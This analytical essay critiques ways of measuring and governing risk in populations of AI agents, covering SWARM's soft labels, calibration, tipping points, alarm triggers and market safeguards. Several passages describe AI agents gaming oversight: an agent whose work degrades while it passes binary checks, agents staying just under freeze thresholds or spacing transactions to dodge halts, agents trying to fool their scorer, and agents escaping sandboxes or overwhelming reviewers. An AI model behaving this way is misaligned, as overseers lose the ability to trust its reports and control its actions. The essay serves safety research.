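A pass mark discards the evaluator's uncertainty and can also hide a gradual decline in an agent's work. Suppose an evaluator passes every interaction with a label of at least 0.5. An agent whose labels fall from 0.85 to 0.55 still passes every time, although its expected rate of harm has tripled from 0.15 to 0.45.

Aiersilan and Savitt simulated an agent that does this. Over 20 rounds and 579 interactions, it built up a good record, then let its quality drift until its work was degraded and it had cut the cost of its interactions by 98%. It still passed the binary checks, which measured how often others accepted its work and how often it passed a benchmark. Four measures based on soft labels detected the decline: the trend in toxicity, the quality gap, the variance in quality, and the shift in the distribution of labels.

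This simulation is fair evidence that a pass mark discards useful information. It is weaker evidence that soft labels would catch a real agent, because the simulation had signals that fell as the agent's work got worse, and real deployments may not. A stricter pass mark might also have caught this agent, but someone would have to know where to set it, and an agent that learned the mark could stay just above it, as the "threshold dancers" in another SWARM scenario do.

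In *Repo Optimizer*, Sen describes a real agent that made a similar saving. Sen, who maintains a framework for coding agents, left one running overnight with instructions to make its own code faster and cheaper. The cost of a run fell from $3–5 to $0.12, and the agent still passed all three benchmark tests. It had switched to a much cheaper model, cut its step limit from 25 to 15, and added an instruction to finish as soon as the tests passed, with no extra verification.

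Sen's account gives no sign that the agent got worse, and most of the changes look sensible. But three passes can't rule that out, especially since one of the changes was to stop checking anything beyond the tests. A soft label would help only if somebody collected signals that the tests miss, such as how often users have to redo the agent's work.

### Can the probabilities be trusted?

The formula limits the toxicity rates SWARM can report. Since *v* lies between −1 and 1 and *k* is 2, *p* can only lie between about 0.12 and 0.88, so the toxicity rate can't fall below about 0.12, however good the agents are. Sharma and colleagues found rates of severe harm well below 1% in Claude conversations, and SWARM couldn't represent a population that safe.

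The choice of *k* also has a large effect. With *k* = 5, the interaction that scored 0.6 would have a label of 0.95 and an expected rate of harm of 0.05 instead of 0.23, even though the interaction itself is the same. For any value of *k*, a score of 0 gives a 50% probability of harm, even in a market where only one interaction in a thousand goes wrong.

In a check on the weights, Aiersilan and Savitt report that adversarial agents had an average label of 0.098 with the standard weights, which is below the formula's minimum of 0.12. Either that check used a steeper curve or a wider range of scores, or the figure is a mistake.

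Choosing the weights also requires judgment. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (2025) argues that anyone who combines measures into a weighted score should justify the weights with evidence and show that a good result on one measure can't undermine the safety of the overall verdict. Aiersilan and Savitt tried other weights, and honest agents always scored far above adversarial ones. But the average label of honest agents ranged from 0.68 with equal weights to 0.87 with most of the weight on task progress. A population of only honest agents could therefore have a toxicity rate of 0.32 or 0.14, depending on the weights, and the project page treats anything above 0.3 as a serious problem.

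Adversarial agents are also the easy case, because they don't try to look good. SWARM's deceptive agents get almost nothing done, but they keep engagement high and rework low. Suppose such an agent makes no progress, has no rework or rejections, and gets the maximum for engagement. Its score is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6, so its label is 0.77, the same as the label of the pair that made real progress on their task.

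Wrong labels can also distort the quality gap. If agents accept deceptive offers labeled 0.77 and reject honest ones labeled 0.70, the gap is positive and the market looks healthy. In Akerlof's market, buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, so SWARM can measure adverse selection only if the evaluator knows more than the buyers do.

### What calibration would take

Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that their conversion of scores into probabilities is uncalibrated, meaning that nobody has checked whether 77% of the interactions given a probability of 0.77 are beneficial. They write that real use would require a large set of human-labelled interactions.

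*ProbGuard* (2026), which estimates the risk that a language model's answer will turn out unsafe, uses two standard tests of calibration. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and a target value. To compute the expected calibration error, the evaluator sorts the predictions into ten equal ranges, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and finds the difference between the average prediction and the average target in each range. The error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of predictions in each range.

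To check SWARM at one point on its scale, an evaluator could take interactions with labels close to 0.77 and have people work out which were beneficial. About 270 interactions would be enough to estimate the true beneficial share to within five percentage points. The evaluator would need to repeat this for other parts of the scale, and again when the agents changed.

Even classifiers built to detect unsafe text are often badly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports expected calibration errors of about 9.5 to 26 percentage points for ten such classifiers, each averaged over seven benchmarks. Larger models weren't always better calibrated, since the largest of three ShieldGemma models did worse than the middle one. The paper uses these figures to promote its own classifier, which had an error of 8.75 points, so the comparison isn't neutral. But there's little reason to expect a simple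 formula to do better. If SWARM's labels were all 15 points too high, a reported toxicity rate of 0.30 would really be 0.45.

An evaluator can also penalise agents for how they write. When Aiersilan and Savitt explicitly told Claude agents to be safe, those agents had slightly higher toxicity scores than the others. They used cautious language about monitoring, which the scoring rules counted as a lack of cooperation. The difference was small and may be due to chance, since none of the 19 statistical comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

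More sophisticated judges have a similar problem. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) compared danger ratings from three language-model judges with those from human annotators, on 194 answers written by other models. The annotators rated 15% of the answers as dangerous, while the judges rated 32% to 55% as dangerous. The judges' main mistake was to rate safe refusals as dangerous when the answer acknowledged a risk but declined to give harmful advice. A market that used such a judge to exclude agents could therefore exclude the careful ones.

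### Harms that an average hides

The toxicity rate is an average, so even with perfectly calibrated labels it can hide a small group of high-risk interactions. Suppose two markets each have 1,000 accepted interactions. In the first, every interaction has a 20% chance of being harmful. In the second, 950 have a 17% chance and 50 have a 77% chance. Both markets have a toxicity rate of 0.20, but the operator of the second would want to know about the 50 high-risk interactions.

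*SHARP* (2026), which measures social harms from language models, reports the average harm among the worst 5% of prompts. For the two invented markets, the equivalent figures would be 0.20 and 0.77. *SHARP* found that models with similar average risk often differed sharply in their worst cases.

It also found that the probability of any harm soon approaches its maximum in those cases and then no longer distinguishes a bad result from a worse one. SWARM's labels would have the same problem near 0.12, their lowest possible value.

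Another option is to report several points in the distribution. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) uses a classifier to estimate the probability of harm for answers to 700 harmful prompts. The headline figure is the share of answers with a probability above 0.4, but the paper also reports seven percentiles, from the 10th to the 99th. SWARM could easily report percentiles too because it keeps the probability for every interaction, and they can't be calculated from a log of passes and fails.

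Chains of interactions need to be measured separately, because each interaction may look acceptable even when the chain as a whole is likely to cause harm. If a task passes through ten interactions that all have the best possible label of 0.88, and their outcomes are independent, the chance that none of them is harmful is only about 28%. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) sets a budget for the total risk an agent may take during a workflow, giving extra weight to rare, severe outcomes. In tests on four models under attack, a larger budget let the agents complete more of their tasks but also let more dangerous steps through.

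These measures account for the severity of harm only if someone measures it. SWARM assigns the same cost to every harmful interaction within a scenario, so a wasted search and a leaked medical record would count equally. The worst 5% of interactions, ranked by probability of harm, might all be wasted searches.

The labels also don't show who bears the harm. The 50 risky interactions in the second market might involve 50 different owners or a single clinic. An operator can check by breaking the results down by owner, but the log may not record people outside the interaction.

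The toxicity rate is calculated per accepted interaction, so it doesn't reflect the size of the market. Agents can also lower it by rejecting almost every interaction, but then hardly any useful work gets done.

### From outcomes to mechanisms

The same rise in the toxicity rate can have different causes that require different responses. Suppose the rate in a market of honest agents rises from 0.26 to about 0.33. Deceptive agents might have arrived, so that a fifth of accepted interactions now have a label of 0.40. The operator should then exclude those agents. Or one agent might have filled a shared database with bad summaries, lowering everyone's average label from 0.74 to 0.67. In that case, the operator should clean the database.

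Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026), the group behind *Institutional AI*, make a general objection of this kind in *Agentic Microphysics*, though they don't discuss SWARM's metrics. They argue that studies of aggregate outcomes can show that something happens in a population of agents, but can't identify which features of the interaction cause it. In a real system, platform design, the similarity of the models, human intervention and timing all act at once.

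The objection applies more to a toxicity rate from a live market than to SWARM as a simulator. An experimenter who runs SWARM can change one rule, keep the rest fixed and see what happens. In the main experiments, the experimenters also wrote the agents' behaviour, so they already know a lot about the mechanism. The soft labels also contain more information than their average. In the example above, the deceptive agents would produce a separate cluster of low labels, while the bad database would lower nearly all of them.

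Pierucci and colleagues propose reproducing the harm from its parts. They study the local exchanges in which one agent's output becomes another's input, a level of analysis they call "agentic microphysics". The variables at this level include who can contact whom, what each agent can see, whether agents act in turn or at the same time, what they remember, and which tools they have. Designers choose all of these, so a harm that depends on one of them may be preventable without any change to the models.

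Their method, "generative safety", has five stages:

1. Choose a risk, such as collusion.
2. Write down a precise hypothesis about which local rules and conditions are enough to produce it.
3. Build those conditions in a controlled environment, see whether the risk appears, and vary them to find out when it does.
4. Test interventions in the same environment.
5. Compare the results with data from real systems.

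The idea comes from social science. In the 1970s Thomas Schelling showed that mild preferences about one's neighbours are enough to produce strongly segregated neighbourhoods. Joshua Epstein later argued that explaining a social pattern requires reproducing it from the behaviour of individuals.

Reproducing a pattern in a simulation shows that a mechanism can cause it, but not that the mechanism does so in practice. For example, a simulation of either collusion or competition could produce matching prices. Pierucci and colleagues therefore set three conditions for a good explanation. It must generate the pattern, identify the process that produces it without assuming the answer, and agree with evidence from real use.

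An experiment on herding, in which agents converge on the same choices because of what others do, illustrates the approach. Agents repeatedly browsed a feed of 48 news items, in a new random order each time, and decided which to endorse. The experimenters hid the number of earlier likes, showed the real number, or showed a false one.

Position affected the agents' choices far more than popularity did. The agents chose almost exclusively from the first few items, even when items further down had many likes. Near the top, having any likes made an item more attractive, but having more of them made no consistent difference. Someone who controlled the ranking could therefore direct the attention of many agents at once, without persuasive content or large numbers of fake likes.

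This finding is useful, and a count of the most popular items would not have revealed it. But the main effect doesn't seem to require a population. A tester could show a single agent a list of 48 items and see that it ignores the bottom 40. A preference for the top of the feed also wouldn't make agents converge on the same items while the order is random, because each agent would see different items there. They would converge only if the platform gave them all the same ranking. That makes the effect closer to a correlated failure than to a collective risk.

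Only the effect of likes depends on other agents, and it was the weaker of the two effects. Pierucci and colleagues also don't report testing any intervention or comparing the results with a real feed, so the experiment covers only the first three of their five stages.

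## Thresholds for a whole population

An operator who can measure the harm in a population still has to decide which readings call for a response. People who write about this use the word "threshold" for three different things:

- A tipping point is a value at which the population itself starts to behave differently, whether or not anyone is watching.
- A trigger is a value at which somebody has undertaken to act.
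- A risk limit is the most risk that a society has decided to accept.

A tipping point is a property of the population, but people choose the triggers and risk limits. Suppose a market breaks down when 25% of its agents are hostile, the hostile share can rise by five percentage points a day, and the operator needs two days to respond. The trigger then has to be below 15%. How far below depends on how often people will accept a breakdown, which experiments on agents can't determine.

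### How a minority can convert a population

Critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents that can move a whole population from one convention to another. A convention is a habit that each member keeps because the others do, such as driving on the left. Committed agents stick to their own choice whatever the others do.

An invented example shows why the change can be so abrupt. In a large population, agents meet in random pairs, and each uses a name for the same object. Ordinary agents use whichever name they heard more often in their last five meetings. Everyone starts with the name Q, except for a share *c* of agents who are committed to M. If *x* is the share of all choices that are M, an ordinary agent hears M at least three times in five meetings with probability

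*g*(*x*) = 10*x*³(1 − *x*)² + 5*x*⁴(1 − *x*) + *x*⁵,

and the population settles when *x* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*g*(*x*). If 16% of agents are committed, M levels off at about 23% of choices. If 17% are committed, the equation has no solution below 100%, so everybody ends up using M.

A bias in the ordinary agents greatly changes the critical mass. If these agents use M whenever they have heard it at least twice in five meetings, M's supporters can overturn Q with about 3% of the population, while Q's supporters would need about 40% to overturn M.

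*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) reports a game like this played by language models. Agents met in pairs, and each picked a letter. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents could see only their own last few meetings, and their instructions didn't mention a wider population. Groups of 24 still agreed on a single letter, within 15 rounds for three of the four models.

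The experimenters then added committed agents to populations that had already settled on one of two letters. The critical mass ranged from 2% with one version of Llama 3 to 67% with Llama 2, depending on the model and on which letter was already in use. In the Llama 3 population of 48, 2% is one agent. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. In a similar experiment with people, which Flint Ashery and colleagues cite, the critical mass was 25%.

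Agents with no history showed no detectable preference between the two letters. The bias came from how they reacted to past meetings. A Llama 3.1 agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, went back to M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it went back to Q only 45% of the time. The experimenters could measure this bias by giving one agent different histories, so a tester doesn't need a population to find it. But a tester would find it hard to guess from those two percentages how small a minority could convert the whole group.

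The exact figures probably won't carry over to agents that do real work. The letters were all equally good, every agent in a population ran on the same model, and those models are now old. For most models, the experimenters also counted a convention as overturned only if it changed within 30 rounds, so a smaller group might have succeeded with more time.

The critical mass can also depend on the structure of group encounters, according to work cited in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026). The paper also warns that language-model agents are still an unreliable way to simulate societies, but that warning is mostly about using them as stand-ins for people, which Flint Ashery and colleagues don't do.

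*Critical Mass*, a theoretical paper on collusion, derives tipping points that depend on the number of agents, how densely they are connected and how much they can communicate. It compares the spread of collusion to percolation, in which one large connected cluster suddenly appears as a random network gains links. In the textbook version, this happens once members average more than one link each. For 100 agents, that means about 1% of the possible pairs are linked, and for 1,000, about 0.1%. If collusion follows this pattern, an operator who watches only the share of bad agents could miss the danger from new connections.

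### Conventions that change in stages

The share of agents needed to overturn a convention can depend on which convention would replace it. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, September 2026) measured this critical mass for every pair of conventions in several sets, using four small open-weight models and a mathematical model of very large populations. The critical mass often depended heavily on the direction of the change. In one DeepSeek population, 3% of agents could replace a certain convention with another, but reversing the change took more than 63%.

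Researchers found that a committed group can sometimes move a population to a new convention by first moving it to an intermediate one, and that this can take a smaller group than a direct change would. Some changes that no group could bring about directly became possible this way. A developer who tests only direct challenges may therefore think a convention is safer than it is.

However, fewer than 10% of routes with one intermediate step needed less total commitment than the direct change, which is fewer than Flint and colleagues would expect from shuffling the same critical masses at random among the pairs. They studied identical agents choosing between equally good labels. Real agents might be less willing to leave a convention that earns them money, such as a minimum price they have all learned to keep.

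The result makes it hard to certify a population as stable with a single number, because the critical mass depends on both the model and the pair of conventions. A developer would have to measure it again after changing the model. Flint and colleagues add that intermediate steps could also help a defender move a population out of a harmful convention.

### SWARM's collapse point

The documentation for SWARM reports a "phase transition" when between 37.5% and 50% of the agents in its simulated markets are adversarial. The project's home page, *System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent Systems*, puts the collapse at 50%.

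Aiersilan and Savitt describe a market of eight agents that kept trading with three adversarial agents (37.5%) and another that collapsed with four (50%). No share between these two can be tested in a market of eight. The fourth adversarial agent may not have caused the collapse, because the two markets also had different payoffs and rules, and two of the four adversarial agents in the market that collapsed could adapt their behaviour.

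A longer run might also give a lower collapse point. According to the documentation, better rules delay the collapse but don't prevent it. Aiersilan and Savitt ran each scenario for 20 epochs, the rounds into which SWARM divides a run, so a market that would have failed in the 25th counts as a survivor.

SWARM's market collapses because, after an early phase of exploitation, agents stop interacting altogether. Aiersilan and Savitt attribute this partly to the safety mechanisms, which eventually shut the system down. Under more lenient rules, the same agents might have kept trading and done more harm. The collapse also works differently from the naming experiments, where committed agents convert the rest. SWARM's agents keep their types throughout, so no honest agent turns hostile.

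The toxicity rate, SWARM's average estimated probability of harm, barely differed between the scenario that collapsed (0.308) and the baseline (0.300). Since it covers only accepted interactions, it is undefined once trade stops. The number of interactions would give an operator better warning of a collapse.

### What should set off an alarm

Tomašev and colleagues propose that automatic monitoring should slow or stop agents when certain indicators pass set values. They suggest watching for:

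- rapid increases in how often agents transact with each other;
- one group of agents taking an abnormal share of computing power or other resources;
- the rate at which agents create new tools;
- the rate at which an existing agent creates new agents;
- sudden jumps in success on benchmark tasks.

The response would depend on how serious the reading was. The system might raise the cost of transactions, limit how often a particular agent can act, quarantine a group, or pause all nonessential activity. After a halt, someone would have to identify the anomaly and, if necessary, contain it before full activity resumed.

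The paper doesn't give a value for any of these indicators, which is understandable because the markets it describes mostly don't exist yet and nobody knows what normal activity in them would look like. But until someone proposes values, it's impossible to say how many harmful events the triggers would catch or how much useful work they would interrupt.

A badly chosen threshold could produce too many false alarms to be workable. Suppose the operator checks each of the five indicators once a minute, and ordinary fluctuations push each one past its threshold in one minute out of 10,000. The operator would then get about one false alarm a week from each indicator, or about five in total. If a full pause required two indicators to pass their thresholds in the same minute, and they fluctuated independently, false pauses would happen only about once in 19 years. The fluctuations probably wouldn't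 be independent, though, so false pauses would be more frequent. A busy shopping day, for example, would increase both transactions and the use of computing power.

Triggers for sudden jumps also miss slow growth. Activity that grows by 5% a day doubles in about two weeks without any single day looking unusual. Tomašev and colleagues suggest monitoring trends in collective capability as well, since a patchwork AGI might emerge gradually.

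Finally, an alarm works as a trigger only if someone is required to act on it. OpenAI had an alert more than two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but nothing required its staff to stop the run.

### Is 0.3 too high?

SWARM does give a number. Its home page treats a toxicity rate above 0.3 as a sign of serious problems.

The baseline scenario, which has three honest agents, one opportunistic agent, one deceptive agent and no rules, scores exactly 0.300. The scenario with strict rules has the same score, with a standard deviation of about 0.01 across five runs, so an alarm at 0.3 would go off in some of its runs and not in others by chance. An operator might reasonably conclude that the unregulated market is already near serious trouble, or that the warning value is too close to normal for this simulation.

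SWARM's payoffs offer a less arbitrary way to choose a threshold. In the baseline, an interaction is worth having only if its probability of harm is below 40%. Payoffs change linearly with that probability, so the market as a whole breaks even when the average probability, its toxicity rate, is 0.40. The break-even rate is about 0.36 in the scenario with strict rules, where Aiersilan and Savitt give harm more weight, and about 0.43 in the scenario that collapsed.

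A warning at 0.3 is below all of these values, so it could serve as a safety margin. But the right margin depends on the costs in each market, which a single value ignores. Breaking even is also a low standard, because a market can meet it while agents profit at the expense of people who never agreed to take part.

The labels behind the toxicity rate are uncalibrated, so nobody should use 0.3 outside the simulator.

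### Agents that stay just under the line

In another SWARM scenario, two honest agents and three "cautious reciprocators" share a market with three "threshold dancers", which Aiersilan and Savitt designed to operate close to the limits of the rules. This market had the highest welfare of the seven scenarios, at 354.80 against 181.38 in the baseline. But its toxicity rate was 0.353, and none of its five runs met the success criteria, which include limits on toxicity.

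The high welfare figure overstates the market's benefit because it leaves out harm to outsiders. At a toxicity rate of 0.353, the average accepted interaction gives its two parties an expected gain of about 0.94 and harms outsiders by about 0.71, for a net benefit of 0.24, compared with 0.50 in the baseline. The threshold dancers' market had high welfare mainly because it had so many interactions.

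Aiersilan and Savitt conclude that fixed thresholds create boundaries that agents can exploit. They write that the dancers stay just below the threshold at which SWARM freezes an agent, and give a toxicity of about 0.35. But their table of scenarios lists a freeze threshold of 0.80 for this market, and 0.35 is the threshold for the scenario with strict rules. If 0.35 is instead the dancers' own toxicity, they stayed far below the threshold.

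A freeze threshold of 0.80 is very lenient, since no interaction in SWARM can have a probability of harm above about 0.88. When Aiersilan and Savitt varied the threshold in the scenario with strict rules, 0.65 and 0.80 gave identical results, which suggests that agents never reached either value. The threshold dancers may have avoided being frozen simply because the threshold was too high to affect them.

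The scenario is therefore fair evidence that a lenient trigger lets harm through, but it is poor evidence that agents can evade a well-placed one. Testing that would require running the same agents with the threshold at 0.35 to see whether they adjust. Even then, the result would depend on how the experimenters programmed the dancers, so agents that learn from being stopped would provide a better test.

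### Should the triggers be secret?

Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to avoid setting off the triggers for a halt, for example by spacing out their transactions. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people or machines aim for it. Tomašev and colleagues propose changing the triggers over time and keeping the exact conditions from participants, much as companies don't know in advance what a financial auditor will examine.

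Uncertainty about a limit can keep agents further below it. Suppose an agent earns one unit per transaction and loses everything if the operator stops it for exceeding the limit. If it knows that the limit is 100 transactions a minute, it will make 99 or 100. If it knows only that the limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 80 to 120, its best choice is 80. At 90, it would have a one-in-four chance of losing everything, so its expected earnings would be 67.5 instead of 80.

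In the same example, if activity up to 100 is harmless, secrecy makes the market lose a fifth of its useful work. Secrecy also does little to deter agents with nothing to lose. The owner of a thousand cheap copies could let some of them run into the limit and tell the rest what happened, at least until the operator changed the limit.

The harder objection is about fairness. A trigger hidden from agents must also be hidden from their owners, who could tell them about it. If a small firm's purchasing agent stops working during its busiest week, the firm needs to know whether it broke a rule, whether the rule was reasonable, and whether a larger competitor got the same treatment. An operator with secret triggers could favour its own agents or cover up a mistake. Honest owners also can't design their agents to comply with a rule they can't read.

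How much this matters depends on what happens after the trigger. A short pause that applies to everyone does limited damage, and the owners can get an explanation afterwards. Tomašev and colleagues also propose freezing the deposits of agents that breach trust and revoking their credentials. People should be able to learn the rules for such penalties in advance and challenge decisions before an independent body. A bank could defend secret fraud filters much more easily than a secret rule for keeping a customer's money.

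A market could publish the kinds of behaviour it monitors, the possible responses and the way to appeal, and keep only the current threshold values secret. Before each period, the operator could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of those values, which would hide them but expose any later change. It would release the values when the period ended, so anyone affected could check whether the operator had applied them correctly. The independent overseers that Tomašev and colleagues want could see them sooner. An operator could still choose unreasonable values, but people could find out and object.

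### How much harm a society accepts

Neither the DeepMind proposal nor SWARM specifies how much harm from a population of agents would be acceptable. Engineers who work on chemical plants, dams and railways have had to answer a similar question for decades, and they use two kinds of limit.

Individual risk is the probability that a particular person dies from an activity in a given year. In its 2001 guidance *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested a limit of one in 10,000 a year for members of the public, and regarded one in a million as broadly acceptable.

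Societal risk concerns accidents that kill many people at once. A plant may pose the same individual risk to its neighbours whether ten people or 10,000 live nearby, but an explosion would be a much bigger disaster in the second case. Engineers describe this with a curve of frequency against number of deaths, or F–N curve:

1. List the accidents that could happen at the site, and estimate the yearly frequency and the number of deaths for each.
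2. For each number *N*, add up the frequencies of all accidents that would kill *N* or more people. The total is *F*(*N*).
3. Plot *F* against *N* and compare the curve with a limit line.

For many years, a Dutch guideline for hazardous sites limited *F*(*N*), the yearly frequency of accidents with *N* or more deaths, to 1/(1,000*N*²) for *N* of at least ten. It allowed an accident with ten or more deaths once in 100,000 years, and one with 100 or more deaths once in 10 million years. Accidents with ten times as many deaths had to be 100 times as rare, reflecting the view that one large disaster is worse than the same number of deaths in separate accidents.

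A limit on the risk from each site doesn't limit the total risk. If a country has 1,000 sites, and each is allowed one ten-death accident per 100,000 years, the country should expect 1,000 × 1/100,000 = 1/100 of an accident a year, or about one a century. That may be acceptable, but someone who approves the sites one at a time never has to consider it. With 100,000 sites, the same limit allows one such accident a year.

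Shared failures make this worse. Suppose the 1,000 sites all use copies of one AI system, and a common flaw makes every site fail on the same day once in 100,000 years. The expected toll is still one death every ten years, but the deaths now come in a single disaster that kills 10,000 people. If we extend the Dutch line that far, it allows such a disaster only once in 100 billion years. The country would exceed that limit by a factor of a million, even though each site met its own limit.

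If a chatbot exposed each of a billion users to a one-in-a-million risk of death every year, about 1,000 people would die annually, even though each user's risk would be at the level that the British guidance calls broadly acceptable. These deaths would happen one at a time, so none would appear on an F–N curve that starts at accidents with ten deaths. A limit for chatbots would need to cover the total number of deaths as well as the largest accidents.

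### Risk limits for AI

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose that AI companies state directly how much risk is too much. One of their examples is a cap on how far a system may raise the likelihood that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. They think regulators should ultimately set such limits. For now, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, they recommend using risk limits to help choose capability thresholds and relying mainly on the capability thresholds.

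Developers' safety frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it doesn't set a maximum frequency for such harm. On an F–N chart, this definition would mark a position on the deaths axis but not the maximum height of the curve. No government or major developer appears to have adopted an F–N limit for AI, whether for a single model or for a population.

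Part of the reason must be that a population-wide threshold is hard to check. Engineers can estimate how often a chemical plant will fail from long records of leaking valves and broken pipes. Without such records, it takes about 300,000 accident-free site-years to show with 95% confidence that accidents happen less than once in 100,000 site-years. With 1,000 sites, that would take 300 years.

A million deployments of an AI system would accumulate that much experience in under four months, but the calculation assumes that the deployments fail independently. If they are copies with a shared flaw, four months without a failure may only show that nothing has triggered the flaw yet.

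## Changing the rules under which agents interact

An operator can reduce the risk from a population of agents by changing the rules for how they interact, without changing the agents themselves. Tomašev and colleagues make such rules the main part of their proposal, which has four layers of defence: the design of the market where agents trade, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. No single layer has to be reliable, because a harmful act has to get past all of them.

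As they acknowledge, this works only if the layers mostly fail independently. Four layers that each stop 90% of harmful acts would let through one act in 10,000 if they fail independently, but one in ten if the same acts defeat every layer. Several of the proposed measures use the same records of who did what, so a fault in those records could weaken several layers at once.

### The market layer

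Suppose a small company wants its purchasing agent to trade in this market. The company first registers the agent in a central directory, under an unforgeable identifier that links the agent and any agents it creates to the verified legal owner. The company also registers a role for the agent, such as data analyst, which determines the tools and databases it may use.

The market is a gated sandbox, an environment cut off from the open internet and the financial system except at a few monitored points. The agent gets outside data through approved channels, and a person checks its payments, messages and code before they can affect anything outside. Agents agree on jobs through smart contracts, programs that release payment only when the work meets set conditions. An ordinary program can't assess the quality of work such as a market analysis, so Tomašev and colleagues propose using an AI judge.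 A tamper-proof log records every transaction.

Before a high-stakes job, an agent has to leave a deposit. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit goes to the injured party or to an insurance pool. The market can also revoke the agent's identifier, and a poor reputation limits its access to future work.

The parts depend on each other. A bad reputation means little if the owner can register the same agent again under a new name, so reputation requires verified identity. Deposits require a log that shows who caused the harm, and their size depends on how often the overseer catches cheats. If an agent can gain $500 by cheating and the overseer catches it one time in ten, the deposit has to be at least $5,000 to make cheating unprofitable. A large firm can easily leave that much in escrow, but a small one may not be able to. If the overseer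 caught half of all cheats, $1,000 would be enough.

Deposits punish misconduct after it happens. Tomašev and colleagues also propose charging agents for ordinary activity that causes small harms to others. Their main example is the shared database that one agent fills with near-duplicates. The market would charge a fee for each new entry based on how closely it resembles existing verified entries, so an agent whose text is 95% redundant would pay much more than one that adds new, verifiable information.

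Ideally the fee would equal the cost to other agents, but similarity is only a rough guide to that cost. A made-up claim may resemble nothing in the database, so a fee based on similarity alone could be lowest for fabrications. Someone would still have to check whether new entries are true. Tomašev and colleagues concede that using such fees more widely would require ways to estimate the value of information for each kind of problem.

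They also suggest a tiny tax on every interaction, modelled on proposed taxes on financial trades, to discourage agents from flooding each other with requests. In Anthropic's queue experiment, agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. A tax of a tenth of a cent per request would have cost $2,400, or about $20 for each accepted request, so agents on a budget would have had good reason to make fewer requests.

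Some rules apply to the whole market. Firewalls separate its parts, so an agent that runs code can call one that reads private data only through a slow, monitored gateway. Circuit breakers slow or stop trading when an indicator passes its threshold.

### The monitoring layer

The market layer generates records and responds automatically. People and programs in the monitoring layer read the records and look for dangers the designers didn't anticipate.

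Tomašev and colleagues want software to monitor transactions and information flows in real time for agents on which many others depend, concentrations of computing power, and possible collusion. Several independent bodies would employ trained human overseers with the authority to investigate and intervene. Other specialists would keep attacking the market to find weaknesses, testing agents both individually and in groups.

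After an accident, investigators would need tools that reconstruct the chain of causes from the logs. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, METR's investigators had to rely on AI agents to read the records. Logs would have to include the agents' instructions, tool use and the state of their environment, as well as their final outputs.

The overseers will often depend on AI too, because agents may interact far faster than people can follow. Weaker models might supervise stronger ones, but Tomašev and colleagues say researchers don't yet fully understand how safe this is as the stronger models approach AGI.

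### Where the design is vulnerable

A fully sealed market would be safer but almost useless, because agents create economic value by affecting the outside world. Every opening that lets them do so is also a possible route for escape or attack. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem, and they suggest starting with narrow, easily controlled uses to find out which openings are safe.

Requiring human approval for every action that affects the outside world is not a sufficient safeguard. If 10,000 agents in a market each took 100 such actions a day, and a person needed one minute to check each action, the market would need about 2,100 reviewers working eight-hour days. Agents might also learn to overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers.

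Safe agents may also cost more, because safety checks take computing power and time. An agent that skips them can charge less and take the business. Tomašev and colleagues propose safety certificates that buyers would pay extra for, though they admit it isn't always possible to estimate the risks of a complex task in advance.

Buyers have more reason to pay for a certificate when they would suffer the harm themselves. Suppose the checks needed for a certificate add 2 cents to the price of a 10-cent job, and without them one job in 100 causes $5 of damage. If the buyer suffers the damage, the checks prevent an average loss of 5 cents per job, so the buyer comes out 3 cents ahead. If a stranger suffers it, the buyer saves 2 cents by choosing an unchecked agent. Certificates can therefore help with harm to buyers, but dealing with harm to anyone else requires charges or penalties.

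Finally, the directory, the log and the penalty system need some central control, and whoever gains that control could switch off the safeguards or use them against others. Tomašev and colleagues say that either powerful people or a patchwork AGI could do this. They call for technical and social measures to keep the people in charge accountable, but don't specify them. The threat from agents is plausible. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent most of their effort trying to fool the program that scored them, and an AI judge that decides who gets paid would be an obvious target for similar attempts.

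### What happened when SWARM charged agents for harm

The DeepMind proposal contains no experiments, but SWARM has versions of several of the same rules. Aiersilan and Savitt tested them by changing one setting at a time and running each configuration five times.

In one test, Aiersilan and Savitt varied *ρ*, the share of the expected harm to outsiders that each party to an interaction has to bear. Raising *ρ* from 0 to 1 left the toxicity rate at 0.315 but reduced total welfare from 262 to −67. They conclude that making agents bear the harm doesn't make their interactions safer by itself, and that making them bear the full amount makes this market unsustainable.

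But the agents in this test follow scripts. The charge lowers their welfare but doesn't affect their behavior, so the toxicity rate couldn't have changed. The welfare figures confirm this. They fall linearly, by about 33 units for every increase of 0.1 in *ρ*, as we'd expect if the experimenters had charged for the same interactions at different rates.

Even the fall in welfare comes mostly from what the total includes, because the two parties' payoffs count the harm to outsiders exactly once only when *ρ* is 0.5. Welfare at that value was 97, which is the best estimate of what the market was worth to everyone, regardless of who bears the harm.

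Agents that could respond to the charge would behave differently. With these payoffs and an equal split of the gains, a self-interested agent that bears half the harm would accept an interaction only if the probability of benefit was above 60%, the point at which everyone together breaks even. An agent that bears all the harm would require a probability above 71%, and so would refuse some worthwhile interactions. The theory behind such charges therefore supports *ρ* = 0.5 rather than the full charge that produced the headline loss.

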